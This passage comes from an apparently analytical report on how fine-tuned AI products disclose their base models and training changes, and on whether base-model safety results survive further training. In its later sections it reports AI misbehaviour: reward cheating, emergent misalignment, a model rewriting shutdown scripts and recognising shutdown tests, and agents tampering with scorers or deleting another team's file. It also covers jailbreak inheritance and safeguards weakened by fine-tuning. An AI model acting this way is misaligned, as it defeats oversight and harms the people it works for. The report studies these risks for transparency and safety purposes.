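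The other account is in SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a form for the European Union market that the company updated on the same day to cover Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI entered Grok 4.5 in the field for "model dependencies". It listed the new model as "Grok 4.6 (fine-tuning of Grok 4.5)" and said that the work had started from Grok 4.5's saved weights. SpaceXAI was therefore vague about the model's origin where it could choose its own words, but precise when it filled in a form with a specific field for it. This is only one example, but it suggests that a rule requiring companies to answer a narrow question could produce a clear answer.

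The form worked less well for disclosing models that supply training data. Asked which models had generated artificial data, SpaceXAI named its own Grok 4.3 and "other models", without identifying them or their makers, so readers cannot tell whether another company's model helped to train Grok 4.5. The model card for Grok 4.6 gives some of this information. Grok 4.5 models generated worked examples for Grok 4.6's fine-tuning, so Grok 4.5 was both the base model and a source of training data.

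The Grok 4.6 card is more informative about testing. It covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, attempts to get round the model's safeguards, child safety, self-harm, honesty and flattery. SpaceXAI states that, unless otherwise noted, the results come from the final version that customers use, so they describe the derived model rather than its parent. The company corrected several results five days after publication, including those for self-harm and one of the hacking tests, and listed the corrections in a change log, so readers who had copied the first figures could find out that they were wrong.

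The ordinary wording in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) leaves the base model unclear. The card says OpenAI scaled up pretraining for the new model while "building on GPT-4o", which could mean that GPT-4.5 started from GPT-4o's weights, or only that OpenAI reused its methods and data. The second reading is more likely, because the card calls GPT-4.5 OpenAI's largest model yet, and a larger network can't simply take over the weights of a smaller one. But readers have to infer this, and they couldn't do so if the two models were the same size.

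OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant describes the training data in a paragraph that begins "Like OpenAI's other models" and could describe any of them. The card also warns that its scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch. Because a product can change while its name stays the same, a company that names a base its maker keeps updating also needs to give the version or date.

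Laboratories sometimes rely openly on tests of a related model. 4o4-ai, an anonymous blog, reports that most of the safety evidence for GPT-5.5 Pro comes from OpenAI's evaluation of the standard GPT-5.5, with extra tests where the Pro version's additional computing power changes the risk. Relying on another model's tests is easier to defend when the two products differ mainly in how much computing they use to answer than when one has had further training. In either case, readers can judge the decision only if the laboratory says which model it tested.

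### The cases side by side

The table shows the range of what companies have done, but not how common each practice is. The cases are hand-picked and include only companies that named their base model or whose undisclosed base model outsiders identified, so any company that successfully hid its base model is missing.

| Product | Release | Base model | When the base became public | Were the changes described? | Were safety results published? |
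|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 27 February 2025 | Unclear | Card mentions "building on GPT-4o" | In general terms | Yes |
| Composer 2 (Cursor) | 19 March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Launch day, through a developer; Cursor confirmed it on 20 March | Yes, in a later technical report | None in the launch post or the report's results |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 18 May 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | At launch | Yes, except for the data | None in the launch post |
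| Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI) | 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.5 | At launch, most clearly in the EU form | Yes, in outline | Yes |
| Tenet (Harvey) | By 27 August 2026 | Kimi K3 | By 27 August 2026 | Yes, in outline | None mentioned by Wu |
| Coding products from Cognition and Cosine | By 27 August 2026 | Kimi, version not given | By 27 August 2026 | Only that they used reinforcement learning | None mentioned by Wu |
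| humain-m3 (Humain) | 3 September 2026 | MiniMax-M3 | At launch | Amount and language of the added text | None mentioned by Liu |

In these cases, openness about the base model did not go together with openness about safety. Cursor plainly named Composer 2.5's base but published no safety results with the model, while OpenAI published safety results for GPT-4.5 but left its relation to GPT-4o unclear. The two products with published safety results come from laboratories that train their own large models and routinely issue cards for them, though not always at launch or for every model. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 without a card five weeks before it published a detailed one for Grok 4.6.

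## Documenting what was changed in training

A customer who knows that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5 can look up the base model, but that will not show how Cursor altered it. To learn this, the customer needs a change record, which is the downstream developer's account of its own training. No standard specifies what the record must contain. A useful one would cover the exact version of the base model, the training stages in order, the data, the compute, any changes to safeguards, and test scores from before and after the training.

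The exact model version matters because anyone repeating a test needs the same weights. The order of the stages matters because each stage starts from the behaviour the previous one produced and can overwrite it. The kinds of training data suggest which skills the developer tried to improve and which it ignored. Compute is a weak guide to how much a model changed, but it helps other developers estimate what a result cost.

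Safeguards include the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests and any filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A downstream developer can strengthen, weaken or remove either, sometimes for good reasons. For instance, a security firm may want a model that will write attack code to test its clients' defences.

### What each company knows

Cursor knows nearly everything about its own training, including which files it loaded, what data it used and how much computing it took. It has the weights of the base model, Kimi K2.5, so it can also measure that model's scores. It can't know how Moonshot filtered the model's original training data, or whether that data contained the answers to a test Cursor later used, unless Moonshot tells it. Upstream developers seldom publish this information. In an August 2026 analysis of sixteen notable open releases, Mozilla's *The State of Open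 Source AI* (2026) found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Each company knows only part of how a fine-tuned model's safeguards were trained. Cursor knows whether it trained Composer 2 on examples of refusals, and Moonshot knows what safety training the base model, Kimi K2.5, had already received. A downstream developer that never tests the base model's refusals could weaken them without noticing, then report in good faith that it had not changed them.

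A record should therefore distinguish between "none", "not known" and "not disclosed", because a blank could mean any of them.

### The record for Composer 2

*Composer 2 Technical Report* is a research paper, not a form, but it contains enough to fill in much of a change record.

| Field | What Cursor discloses in the report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | Kimi K2.5, with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token | The exact release or file |
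| Training stages | Continued pretraining on short and then long sequences, a short round of fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | The length of each stage |
| Data | Mostly code for continued pretraining; a breakdown of the reinforcement learning tasks by type | Named sources, number of tokens, number of tasks |
| Compute | The type of chip and the number formats | The total, and how it divides between stages |
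| Safeguards | Nothing | Whether Cursor kept, changed or tested Kimi K2.5's safeguards |
| Scores before and after | Three coding benchmarks | Scores between stages; any safety test |

Cursor is most open about its methods. For example, it gives the formula for a penalty that discourages the model from wasting effort during reinforcement learning:

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1 − *q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

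Here *x* is a weighted total of the model's effort on a task, counting the text it writes and reads, its tool calls and its turns. Each extra unit of effort adds a penalty of (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*), which starts at 1 and shrinks as *x* grows, at a rate set by *k* and *q*. If *k* were 1 and *q* were 0.5, the penalty per unit would fall to a half when *x* reached 3 and a tenth when it reached 99. The model therefore learns to be quick on easy tasks without giving up early on hard ones.

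Cursor doesn't publish *k*, *q* or the weights inside *x*, so readers know that it trained the model to save effort, but not how strongly. This could matter to customers, because checking its own work also takes the model tool calls, and a severe penalty might discourage it from checking.

The report is much less specific about data. It explains that during reinforcement learning the model never trained on the same problem twice and that Cursor favoured harder problems in the later stages, but it doesn't give the number of problems. The section on compute equipment runs to several pages and even covers the rounding of individual calculations, but it doesn't give the total compute used. Cursor has published its share of the compute elsewhere, but readers can't calculate the amount without the total.

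The record also can't show how much each stage contributed. Cursor reports scores for Kimi K2.5 and for the finished Composer 2, but none for the model after continued pretraining alone. To study that stage, it gave a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, three different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each version through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The better a version predicted code before reinforcement learning, the higher the reward it earned after a fixed number of steps. This is decent evidence that continued pretraining helps, but it comes from three versions of a model with about 3% as many weights, and it doesn't show how much of Composer 2's improvement came from this stage.

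The safeguards row is empty. Cursor restricted internet access from the practice environments during training to limit any effect on the outside world, but customers can't infer from this how the finished model behaves. The report gives no scores for Cursor's tests of the model's behaviour, and neither the main text nor the appendices contain a safety evaluation. Readers can't tell whether Cursor ran safety tests and left them out.

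### Why the base model's scores belong in the record

A score for the finished model measures how good it is, but not how much the downstream developer contributed. The estimate of that contribution depends on which score for the base model a company uses. The table compares the results for Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2.

| Test | Kimi K2.5, measured by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Apparent gain in points |
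|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 8.6 or 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 14.4 or 10.9 |
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None | 61.3 | 25.3 |

Cursor's training produced either a clear improvement or almost none on SWE-bench Multilingual, depending on which of two scores for Kimi K2.5 is used as the baseline. The scores differ because Cursor and Moonshot ran the model inside different software, which gives a coding model its instructions and tools. Cursor kept its instructions for this test minimal, adding "please solve this github issue" to each problem and giving no advice about writing or running tests.

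The report gives both Cursor's scores and the makers' own scores for four models, and all four did worse in Cursor's set-up. Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower and GLM-5 6.4 points lower, while two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus scored 2.0 and 2.4 points lower. Composer 2 had an advantage because Cursor had trained it with the same tools used in the test. Part of its 8.6-point gain may therefore come from familiarity with Cursor's software, which is useful to people who use Cursor, rather than from better programming ability.

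The 0.7-point figure may instead understate the gain, because it compares Composer 2 in a set-up that seems to lower scores with Kimi K2.5 in one that suited it. Composer 2 might also score higher in Moonshot's set-up, but the report doesn't include that result. A fair comparison would run both models in both set-ups. Cursor claims only "similar performance" to the base model on this test, but considerably better performance on Terminal-Bench, where the gain is at least 10.9 points whichever base score is used.

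CursorBench shows the largest gain and is the hardest to check, because only Cursor can run it. Cursor built it from its own engineers' coding sessions. A typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the two versions of SWE-bench that Cursor examined, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. Cursor has good reason to keep the tasks private, because models often learn the answers to public tests during training. OpenAI stopped reporting one version of SWE-bench after finding that leading models could reproduce correct fixes from memory.

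But Cursor also designed the training to resemble that kind of work, so the 25.3 points are best read as the gain on the job Cursor trained the model to do, in the software where it will do it. A Cursor customer may care about that most. A company deciding whether to use Composer 2's methods for a different purpose would learn more from the public tests.

A change record should give two scores for the base model, the one the developer measured in its own set-up and the one the upstream developer published, and describe how the set-ups differ. The same layout would work for safety tests, such as measuring the share of dangerous requests each model refuses.

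### What gets lost between releases

A change record can cite the upstream developer's description of anything the downstream developer left unchanged, instead of repeating it. This works only if readers can tell which earlier descriptions still apply, and companies often leave that unclear even for their own models.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) examined 41 releases from 17 model families, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Islam and Zaman scored each release on 24 yes-or-no criteria about its pretraining, such as whether the developer disclosed the size of the data or the type and number of chips. ChatGPT drafted scores from the developers' documents, and both researchers then checked every score. They counted an older document only if the developer had stated that it still applied to the newer model.

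In ten of the families, each release was compared with the one before it, for a total of 24 comparisons. The total score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Overall, releases lost credit on a criterion 38 times and gained it 28 times.

Some of the losses don't show in the totals. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from a family that publishes its training data and code, both scored 17 out of 24, but OLMo 3 gained three criteria and lost three others, including the one for disclosing which models it derives from. Meta's first Llama report named seven data sources with the share of each, such as 67% from the web archive Common Crawl. The Llama 2 report mentioned only a new mix of publicly available sources. The Llama 3.1 report explained much more about how Meta processed the data, but it still didn't name the sources and their shares.

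A "loss" in this study doesn't mean that a company withdrew a document or changed what it did. The company may often have kept the old procedure without mentioning it. The sample also favours well-documented models, because nearly every release needed a technical report to qualify. Islam and Zaman left out fine-tuning, so they didn't measure how well companies like Cursor describe their own changes.

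Inherited documentation can still be incomplete. Every release in the sample had a description of its training stages, but only 17 of the 41 met the criterion for disclosing what the model derives from. A developer could meet it by stating that the model has no parent, so the other 24 releases had neither a full account of their origins nor a clear statement that the model had no parent.

None of the 41 met the criterion for *train-test overlap*, which requires the developer to report how much of each test appeared in the training data. This gap affects change records because, if the base model's training data included a test's answers, its "before" score is too high and the downstream developer's gain looks too small.

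Islam and Zaman recommend identifying, for each release, which earlier descriptions still apply, which have changed, and where to find them. For Composer 2, Cursor might state that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is the same as Kimi K2.5's, and link to Moonshot's description of it. This would take only a few lines, and readers would not have to guess.

### Who discloses model dependencies

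The 24 criteria come from a broader survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators for their main model. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have run the Index since 2023. The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the project's page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

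The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. But the researchers also made the test harder and kept only nine indicators unchanged, so the drop in scores doesn't measure only a decline in openness.

One of the new indicators covers model dependencies. To meet it, a company must name every model that its own directly depends on or derives from and give the method, such as fine-tuning, merging or distillation, or else state that there are none. Seven of the 13 companies met it. The paper doesn't name them, but Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on the group of four indicators that includes this one, so the seven must be AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer.

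The seven didn't necessarily build on other companies' models, and the other six aren't necessarily hiding that they did, since a company that trains everything itself fails the indicator if it never says so.

The Index also supports treating lineage and safety testing as separate disclosures. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. All of these except OpenAI also met the indicator for dependencies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Writer met the indicator for dependencies but not the one for risk testing, and five companies met neither. The sample is small and consists mostly of companies that train their own large models, so it can't show how common either disclosure is among companies that adapt someone else's.

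Wan and colleagues also have a sensible rule for information a company doesn't have. If a developer rents computing power and the supplier won't reveal the energy use, the developer can still earn the point by disclosing that it lacks the figure and naming the supplier. A change record could follow the same rule. For example, Cursor could write "not known to us; ask Moonshot" beside the pretraining data, so that readers wouldn't mistake the gap for concealment.

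### Fine-tuned models without their base's documentation

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark developed at Bundesdruckerei, a Berlin company, to help German public bodies choose a language model. One part scores the public documentation of 39 models from 13 providers, including third-party fine-tunes. The team took 20 questions from a documentation form that accompanies the European Union's AI Act and added one about whether the provider had signed the related code of practice. Each answer earned up to two points, for a maximum of 42.

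The average was 26.9 points. Providers earned 93.6% of the available points for identifying their models, but only 48.4% for training and data and 11.5% for compute and energy. The identification score averages questions about the version, release date and authenticity with one about the base model, so we can't tell from it how many fine-tuners named their base model.

The lowest score, 18, went to Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral 8x7B, which the American group Nous Research fine-tuned from a Mistral model. Dalerci and colleagues write that a fine-tuned model may keep the base model's functions "but not its documentation". They found that fine-tuners such as Nous Research typically describe their own changes without repeating what the original developer disclosed about data and compute. This lowers their scores on those questions, even if the information is available elsewhere.

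A link to the base model's documents would solve part of this problem only if those documents contain the missing information. Islam and Zaman gave Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B just one point out of 24 for its pretraining disclosure. That point must have been for describing its training stages, since every release in their sample earned it. Nous Research could have linked to everything Mistral published and still told readers almost nothing about the original data. Downstream developers can't pass on information that the base model's developer never published, so an incomplete record isn't always their fault.

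### Formats for recording lineage

Developers already have several formats for recording where a model came from. The simplest is the block of machine-readable data at the top of a Hugging Face model card. The uploader can list one or more parent models in the `base_model` field and use another field to specify whether the new model is a fine-tune, a merge, a quantized copy or an adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works only with its base model. Hugging Face uses these entries to draw a family tree on the model's page.

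The field takes seconds to fill in and can record both parents of a merge, but it is too coarse to document what changed in training. If Cursor put Composer 2 on the site, the label "fine-tune" would have to cover the continued pretraining, the worked examples and the reinforcement learning. A model that someone had adjusted for ten minutes would have the same label. The entry also links to the base model's page, where the owner can later replace the files, rather than to a fixed version. Many uploaders leave the field blank.

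An *AI bill of materials* adds models and datasets to a software bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a program's components. Security teams already use software bills of materials to find out which products contain a component with a known flaw. If researchers discovered a hidden fault in Kimi K2.5, a company with AI bills of materials could search them for every product built on the model, including products whose names don't mention Kimi.

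The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP. SPDX has covered AI since version 3.0, published in 2024. It records lineage as links between entries, so a model can be listed as a "descendant of" another model and "trained on" a dataset. A chain of these links could run from Composer 2 through Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K2. SPDX also has fields for test results, a four-level safety risk rating, and training settings, which could include the missing values of *k* and *q*.

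CycloneDX has supported machine learning models since version 1.5, published in 2023. A model's entry can contain a whole model card. A section called "pedigree" lists the model's ancestors and can hold notes on what the developer changed. Another section can set out the steps of a process in order, such as the stages of training.

Both formats can also store a *hash*, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. A hash of the Kimi K2.5 weights would fill the first gap in Composer 2's record by identifying exactly which files Cursor started from. It would not prove that Cursor used those files, because developers enter this information themselves.

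Most fields are optional in both formats, so a file can be valid and still leave out the base model. Neither format has a dedicated field for the base model's scores in the same test set-up, or for a list of safeguards the developer changed. The 20 questions that Dalerci and colleagues took from the EU form have similar gaps. They cover the name and version of any earlier model, the main training stages and the amount of compute, but not scores before and after fine-tuning. Developers can add all of this in free text, but software can't easily compare free text across products.

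## Whether a base model's safety results hold after further training

Suppose a laboratory finds that Kimi K2.5 refuses 95 out of 100 requests to write malicious software. That result applies to Moonshot's weights, which Cursor changed through further training to make Composer 2. Cursor's technical report contains no safety evaluation, so a customer who learns the base model's name might assume that Composer 2 also refuses about 95% of such requests. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how much Cursor's training could have changed the refusal rate.

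Let *b* be the share of a test that the base model fails, and *d* the share that the derived model fails. Then

*d* = *b* + Δ

where Δ is the change due to further training. A published test of the base gives only *b*. To judge the derived model from it, a reader also needs to know how large Δ could be. If training of that kind never moves the failure rate by more than two points, a base that fails 5% of the time is nearly as informative as a new test. If it sometimes moves the rate by 60 points, the 5% is almost no help.

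Further training can leave a flaw in place, so that Δ is close to zero. It can weaken a safeguard, which makes Δ positive, or strengthen one, which makes Δ negative. It can also produce behaviour that nobody tested the base model for, so there is no *b* to start from.

### How far safeguards weaken

Qi and colleagues (2023) published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* when Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo were making customisation common. They found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken a model's refusals, though by less than deliberate attempts to weaken them did. A likely reason is that refusing is a learned behaviour, stored in the same weights as everything else the model does, and training on examples without refusals does nothing to preserve it.

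*SafeGene* (2026) estimates the size of the effect using five model families, each fine-tuned for four tasks and then tested on three safety benchmarks. Attacks succeeded 32.21% of the time on the original models and 39.91% of the time after fine-tuning, an average increase of 7.7 percentage points. A reader could almost allow for this by treating every base model's safety score as somewhat too favorable.

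But results vary widely around the average. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and put them to 15 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the answers, and human experts checked a sample. The table shows the models that can be matched by name to a general-purpose model in the same study.

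| Model | Unsafe answers | Difference from the general model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** (general model) | 1.6% | |
| FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | 4.5% | +2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | +3.2 |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | +22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | +59.6 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** (general model) | 20.7% | |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | 22.6% | +1.9 |
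| FuseChat-Qwen2.5-7B-SFT | 26.9% | +6.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave about 18 unsafe answers to the 1,100 questions, and UltraMedical gave about 673. 47.5% of UltraMedical's answers contained concrete harmful guidance, compared with 1.5% of the Llama model's.

The two Aloe models belong to the same medical series, but one is built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama version gave slightly more unsafe answers than the Qwen version, although a hospital going by the general models' scores would expect it to be far safer. Of the two FuseChat models, the Llama version was still much safer. A base model's good safety score therefore did not always carry over after further training, and the score alone wasn't enough to predict whether it would.

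Some of these gaps may not be losses. Meta publishes Llama 3.1 8B both as a raw pretrained model and as the "Instruct" version in the table, and the names "Aloe" and "UltraMedical" don't show which version their developers started from. If a developer started from the raw version, the product never had Meta's safety training, and 1.6% is the wrong figure to compare it with. The customer is misled in either case, but naming the exact base version would prevent that wrong comparison.

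Researchers need the same information to measure Δ. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which studied public derivatives of two small models, selected them from Hugging Face's family trees and favoured those with a documented origin. Such a study can't include derivatives whose makers never named a base, and there is no particular reason to think they are as safe as the documented ones.

### Languages, random variation and unreliable graders

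A developer who repeats only the base model's published tests can still miss a loss of safeguards, because most published tests are in English. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned small models on harmless data in several languages, then tested each one in English and in its fine-tuning language on requests it should refuse. Fine-tuning the one-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 in any of these languages except Irish made it much more compliant, often doubling its compliance rate. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, the four-billion-weight version complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. This matters for products like humain-m3, whose further training was mainly in Arabic.

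Δ also varies even when the training recipe stays the same. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 saved copies of models fine-tuned from two bases. Models trained on the same data with the same settings received different harmfulness scores when only the random seed differed. The seed is a number that sets, for example, the order of the training examples. Scores also changed with the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each word is. A difference of a point or two between one test of the base and one test of the derivative may therefore be noise, but UltraMedical's 59.6-point difference is very unlikely to be.

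The grader can also distort safety results. Safety testers usually have another model, called a guard, label each answer as safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning changes the style of a model's answers as well as their substance, and the guard may label answers differently because of the new style. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends also giving the fine-tuned model harmless questions and scoring the answers with the same guard. If the guard starts to mark these answers as unsafe, part of the apparent loss of safety comes from the guard.

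Nearly all the fine-tuned models of known size in these studies are small. The open models Li and colleagues tested have three to eight billion weights, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. The studies' figures are good evidence that Δ can be large and hard to predict, but we can't use them to determine its value for Composer 2.

### Flaws that stay in the weights

A flaw in the base model can also survive fine-tuning. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models inherit their base models' weaknesses to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Downstream developers can therefore use a published list of the base model's known weaknesses to decide what to check in their own models.

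A flaw that the base model's own tests didn't reveal is harder to deal with. *Qwen3.7-Max Challenges Google for Third Place, AI Saves Whales*, an issue of DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes an experiment by Xinyue Liu and colleagues from three American universities on models' memorisation of books. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into paragraphs of fiction, a service that a writing app might well sell. They measured how much of a published book each model would reproduce word for word, counting only runs of five words or more.

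Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced 7.36% of the text it was tested on. After fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models were tested on 51 books by 32 other authors, and they reproduced more than 40% of the text of 36 of those books. The highest figure was 91.9%, from GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on artificial text had almost no such effect, which suggests that the models were recalling books from their original training. GPT-4o had passed a reasonable test because it reproduced little of the text, even though the text was already in its weights. Testing a model's answers therefore can't show that it hasn't stored such text, and a downstream developer may accidentally cause the model to reproduce it.

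### What the base developer's choices cost later

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the upstream developer trains a model to meet one goal and the downstream developer has a different one. Their example is fairness, meaning here that a model's output shouldn't depend on a sensitive attribute such as a person's sex.

In their mathematical version, a base model is a weighted sum of features that it has learned to detect in the input *x*:

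*f*(*x*) = *w*₁φ₁(*x*) + *w*₂φ₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙφₙ(*x*)

Fine-tuning keeps the features φ and replaces the weights *w* with new weights *r*. Let ε_base be the most that the base's output still depends on the attribute its developer cared about, and ε_derived the same quantity after fine-tuning. Let η be how much the derived model depends on a second attribute, which the downstream developer wants it to ignore. The theorem gives a floor and a ceiling for ‖*r*‖, the overall size of the new weights:

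(ε_derived / ε_base) · *C*₁ ≤ ‖*r*‖ ≤ η · *C*₂

*C*₁ and *C*₂ depend on the models' features and weights. The downstream developer can undo the base model's fairness by letting ε_derived grow, which raises the lower bound, and can pursue its own fairness goal by making η small, which lowers the upper bound. As the bounds get closer, the developer has fewer weights to choose from and must give up some accuracy or part of its own goal.

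Hopkins and colleagues then trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. Water birds are usually photographed in front of water, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background, and fairness here meant not doing so. The team trained base models with fairness penalties of different strengths, then fine-tuned each with a range of further penalties. The stronger the base model's penalty, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness the fine-tuned models could achieve. The choice of fairness measure also mattered more in training the base model than in fine-tuning.

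The test used small image classifiers, and the theorem assumes that fine-tuning doesn't change the features, whereas Cursor's training could change every weight in Kimi K2.5. The result still gives the downstream developer a reason to want to know how the base model was trained as well as how it scored, because two base models with the same accuracy can differ considerably in what further training can achieve.

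### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

A base model's safety results are least useful for behaviour that begins in the downstream developer's own training. One example is Composer 2.5's cheating on practice tasks, which Cursor reported at launch. A more surprising example is *emergent misalignment*, a term that *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) uses for models that behave badly across a broad range of questions after fine-tuning on something narrow. Jan Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025, after models they had trained to write insecure code began to give hostile or harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

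The effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tried to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models and found it consistently in only two, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Both had more than 200 billion weights, and the effect grew with size across the 12 models (a correlation of 0.67). This is somewhat reassuring for people who adapt small models, but less so for buyers of commercial products, because Kimi K2.5 and humain-m3 both have well over 200 billion weights.

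A good score for the base model (a low *b*) doesn't seem to limit how much fine-tuning worsens its behavior (Δ). In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) compared four models that differed in what their pretraining data included about AI. The model trained on extra text about well-behaved AI systems at first misbehaved much less than the others. The team then fine-tuned all four on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Every dataset made every model misaligned, and no kind of pretraining consistently did better than the rest.

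The base model still provides some information, though. Before any narrow fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of models reading the test questions, and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. A laboratory might one day screen base models this way, but the method requires the model's weights, so a customer who has only the scores on a model card can't use it.

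Developers can reduce the risk by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually mastered the task before they became misaligned, so stopping early prevented misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. Zhang and colleagues tried other training schedules and found no convincing case of a model that learned its narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned. The two results are compatible because stopping early gives up some performance, which a company that sells specialist skill may not want to lose.

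Fixes can also hide the problem from testers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises work by Dubiński and colleagues on three mitigations that companies use in production. All three lowered the rate of bad behaviour, but some of the remaining bad behaviour appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless ones. A developer that retests with a standard list of questions could miss it. The retest should also include questions asked in contexts that resemble the training data.

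A model can also acquire new behaviour through *subliminal learning*. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait by training on text another model wrote, even if the text has no visible connection to the trait. For example, a model with a particular preference might generate lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists might come to share the preference. The effect depended on the two models having the same or nearly the same base, and filtering the text for signs of the trait didn't prevent it.

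Knowing both the base model and the sources of artificial data is therefore more useful than knowing only one. Inkling was trained on text by Kimi K2.5 but did not start from its weights, so it is unlikely to have picked up Kimi's traits through subliminal learning. Grok 4.6 started from Grok 4.5's weights and also trained on examples that Grok 4.5 models wrote, so a hidden trait in one of those models could have reached it through the weights or the text. Composer 2.5 might resemble either case, because Cursor hasn't disclosed which model generated its practice tasks.

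### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A company that hosts its own model can add guardrails, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Someone who downloads the model's weights doesn't get these programs. Tests of the hosted service and of the weights can therefore give quite different results, even though both have the same model name.

The *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) by Concordia AI, a safety organisation that runs a risk-monitoring platform in China, shows that the model's safety results differed with and without guardrails. In tests where the model faced being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points,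 with the largest gain for biological risks.

DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed the fee in advance, but it had no say over the tests or the findings. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised shutdown tests as tests, so it might behave better or worse in real use than the shutdown figures suggest.

A company that builds on the downloaded weights should start from the 40% figure, which was measured without guardrails, because the 12% figure describes a service the company isn't selling. Its own product might score better than 40% if it adds filters, or worse if its training makes the model more persistent in completing tasks.

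DeepSeek has since written this distinction into its release policy. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy of 3 December requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights. Before releasing weights, DeepSeek will remove the external guardrails and repeat its tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. Future model cards must also state which risks the company evaluated. Downstream developers would then have results for something close to the model they download, although DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis for the most capable models.

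Retesting without guardrails measures the weights as released but doesn't make them resistant to later training. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed open-weight releases from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba. It recorded no tamper-resistant safeguards (protections designed to survive modification) for any of them.

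Fine-tuning through a company's own service is a partial exception, because the company keeps the weights and can keep its filters around the fine-tuned model. The institute's table lists safety measures for the fine-tuning services that cover Anthropic's and Google's models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that the company can detect abuse and withdraw access, while nobody can recall downloaded weights. The paper also argues that tested and deployed models differ more with each generation of derivatives. This is plausible, but the experiments described above mostly measure a single round of fine-tuning, so they can't show whether changes from successive rounds add up or partly cancel out.

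### One maker's models can differ widely

Customers who don't know the base model may rely on the maker's reputation, but recent tests by the security company Gray Swan suggest that this is a poor substitute. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated as agents in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

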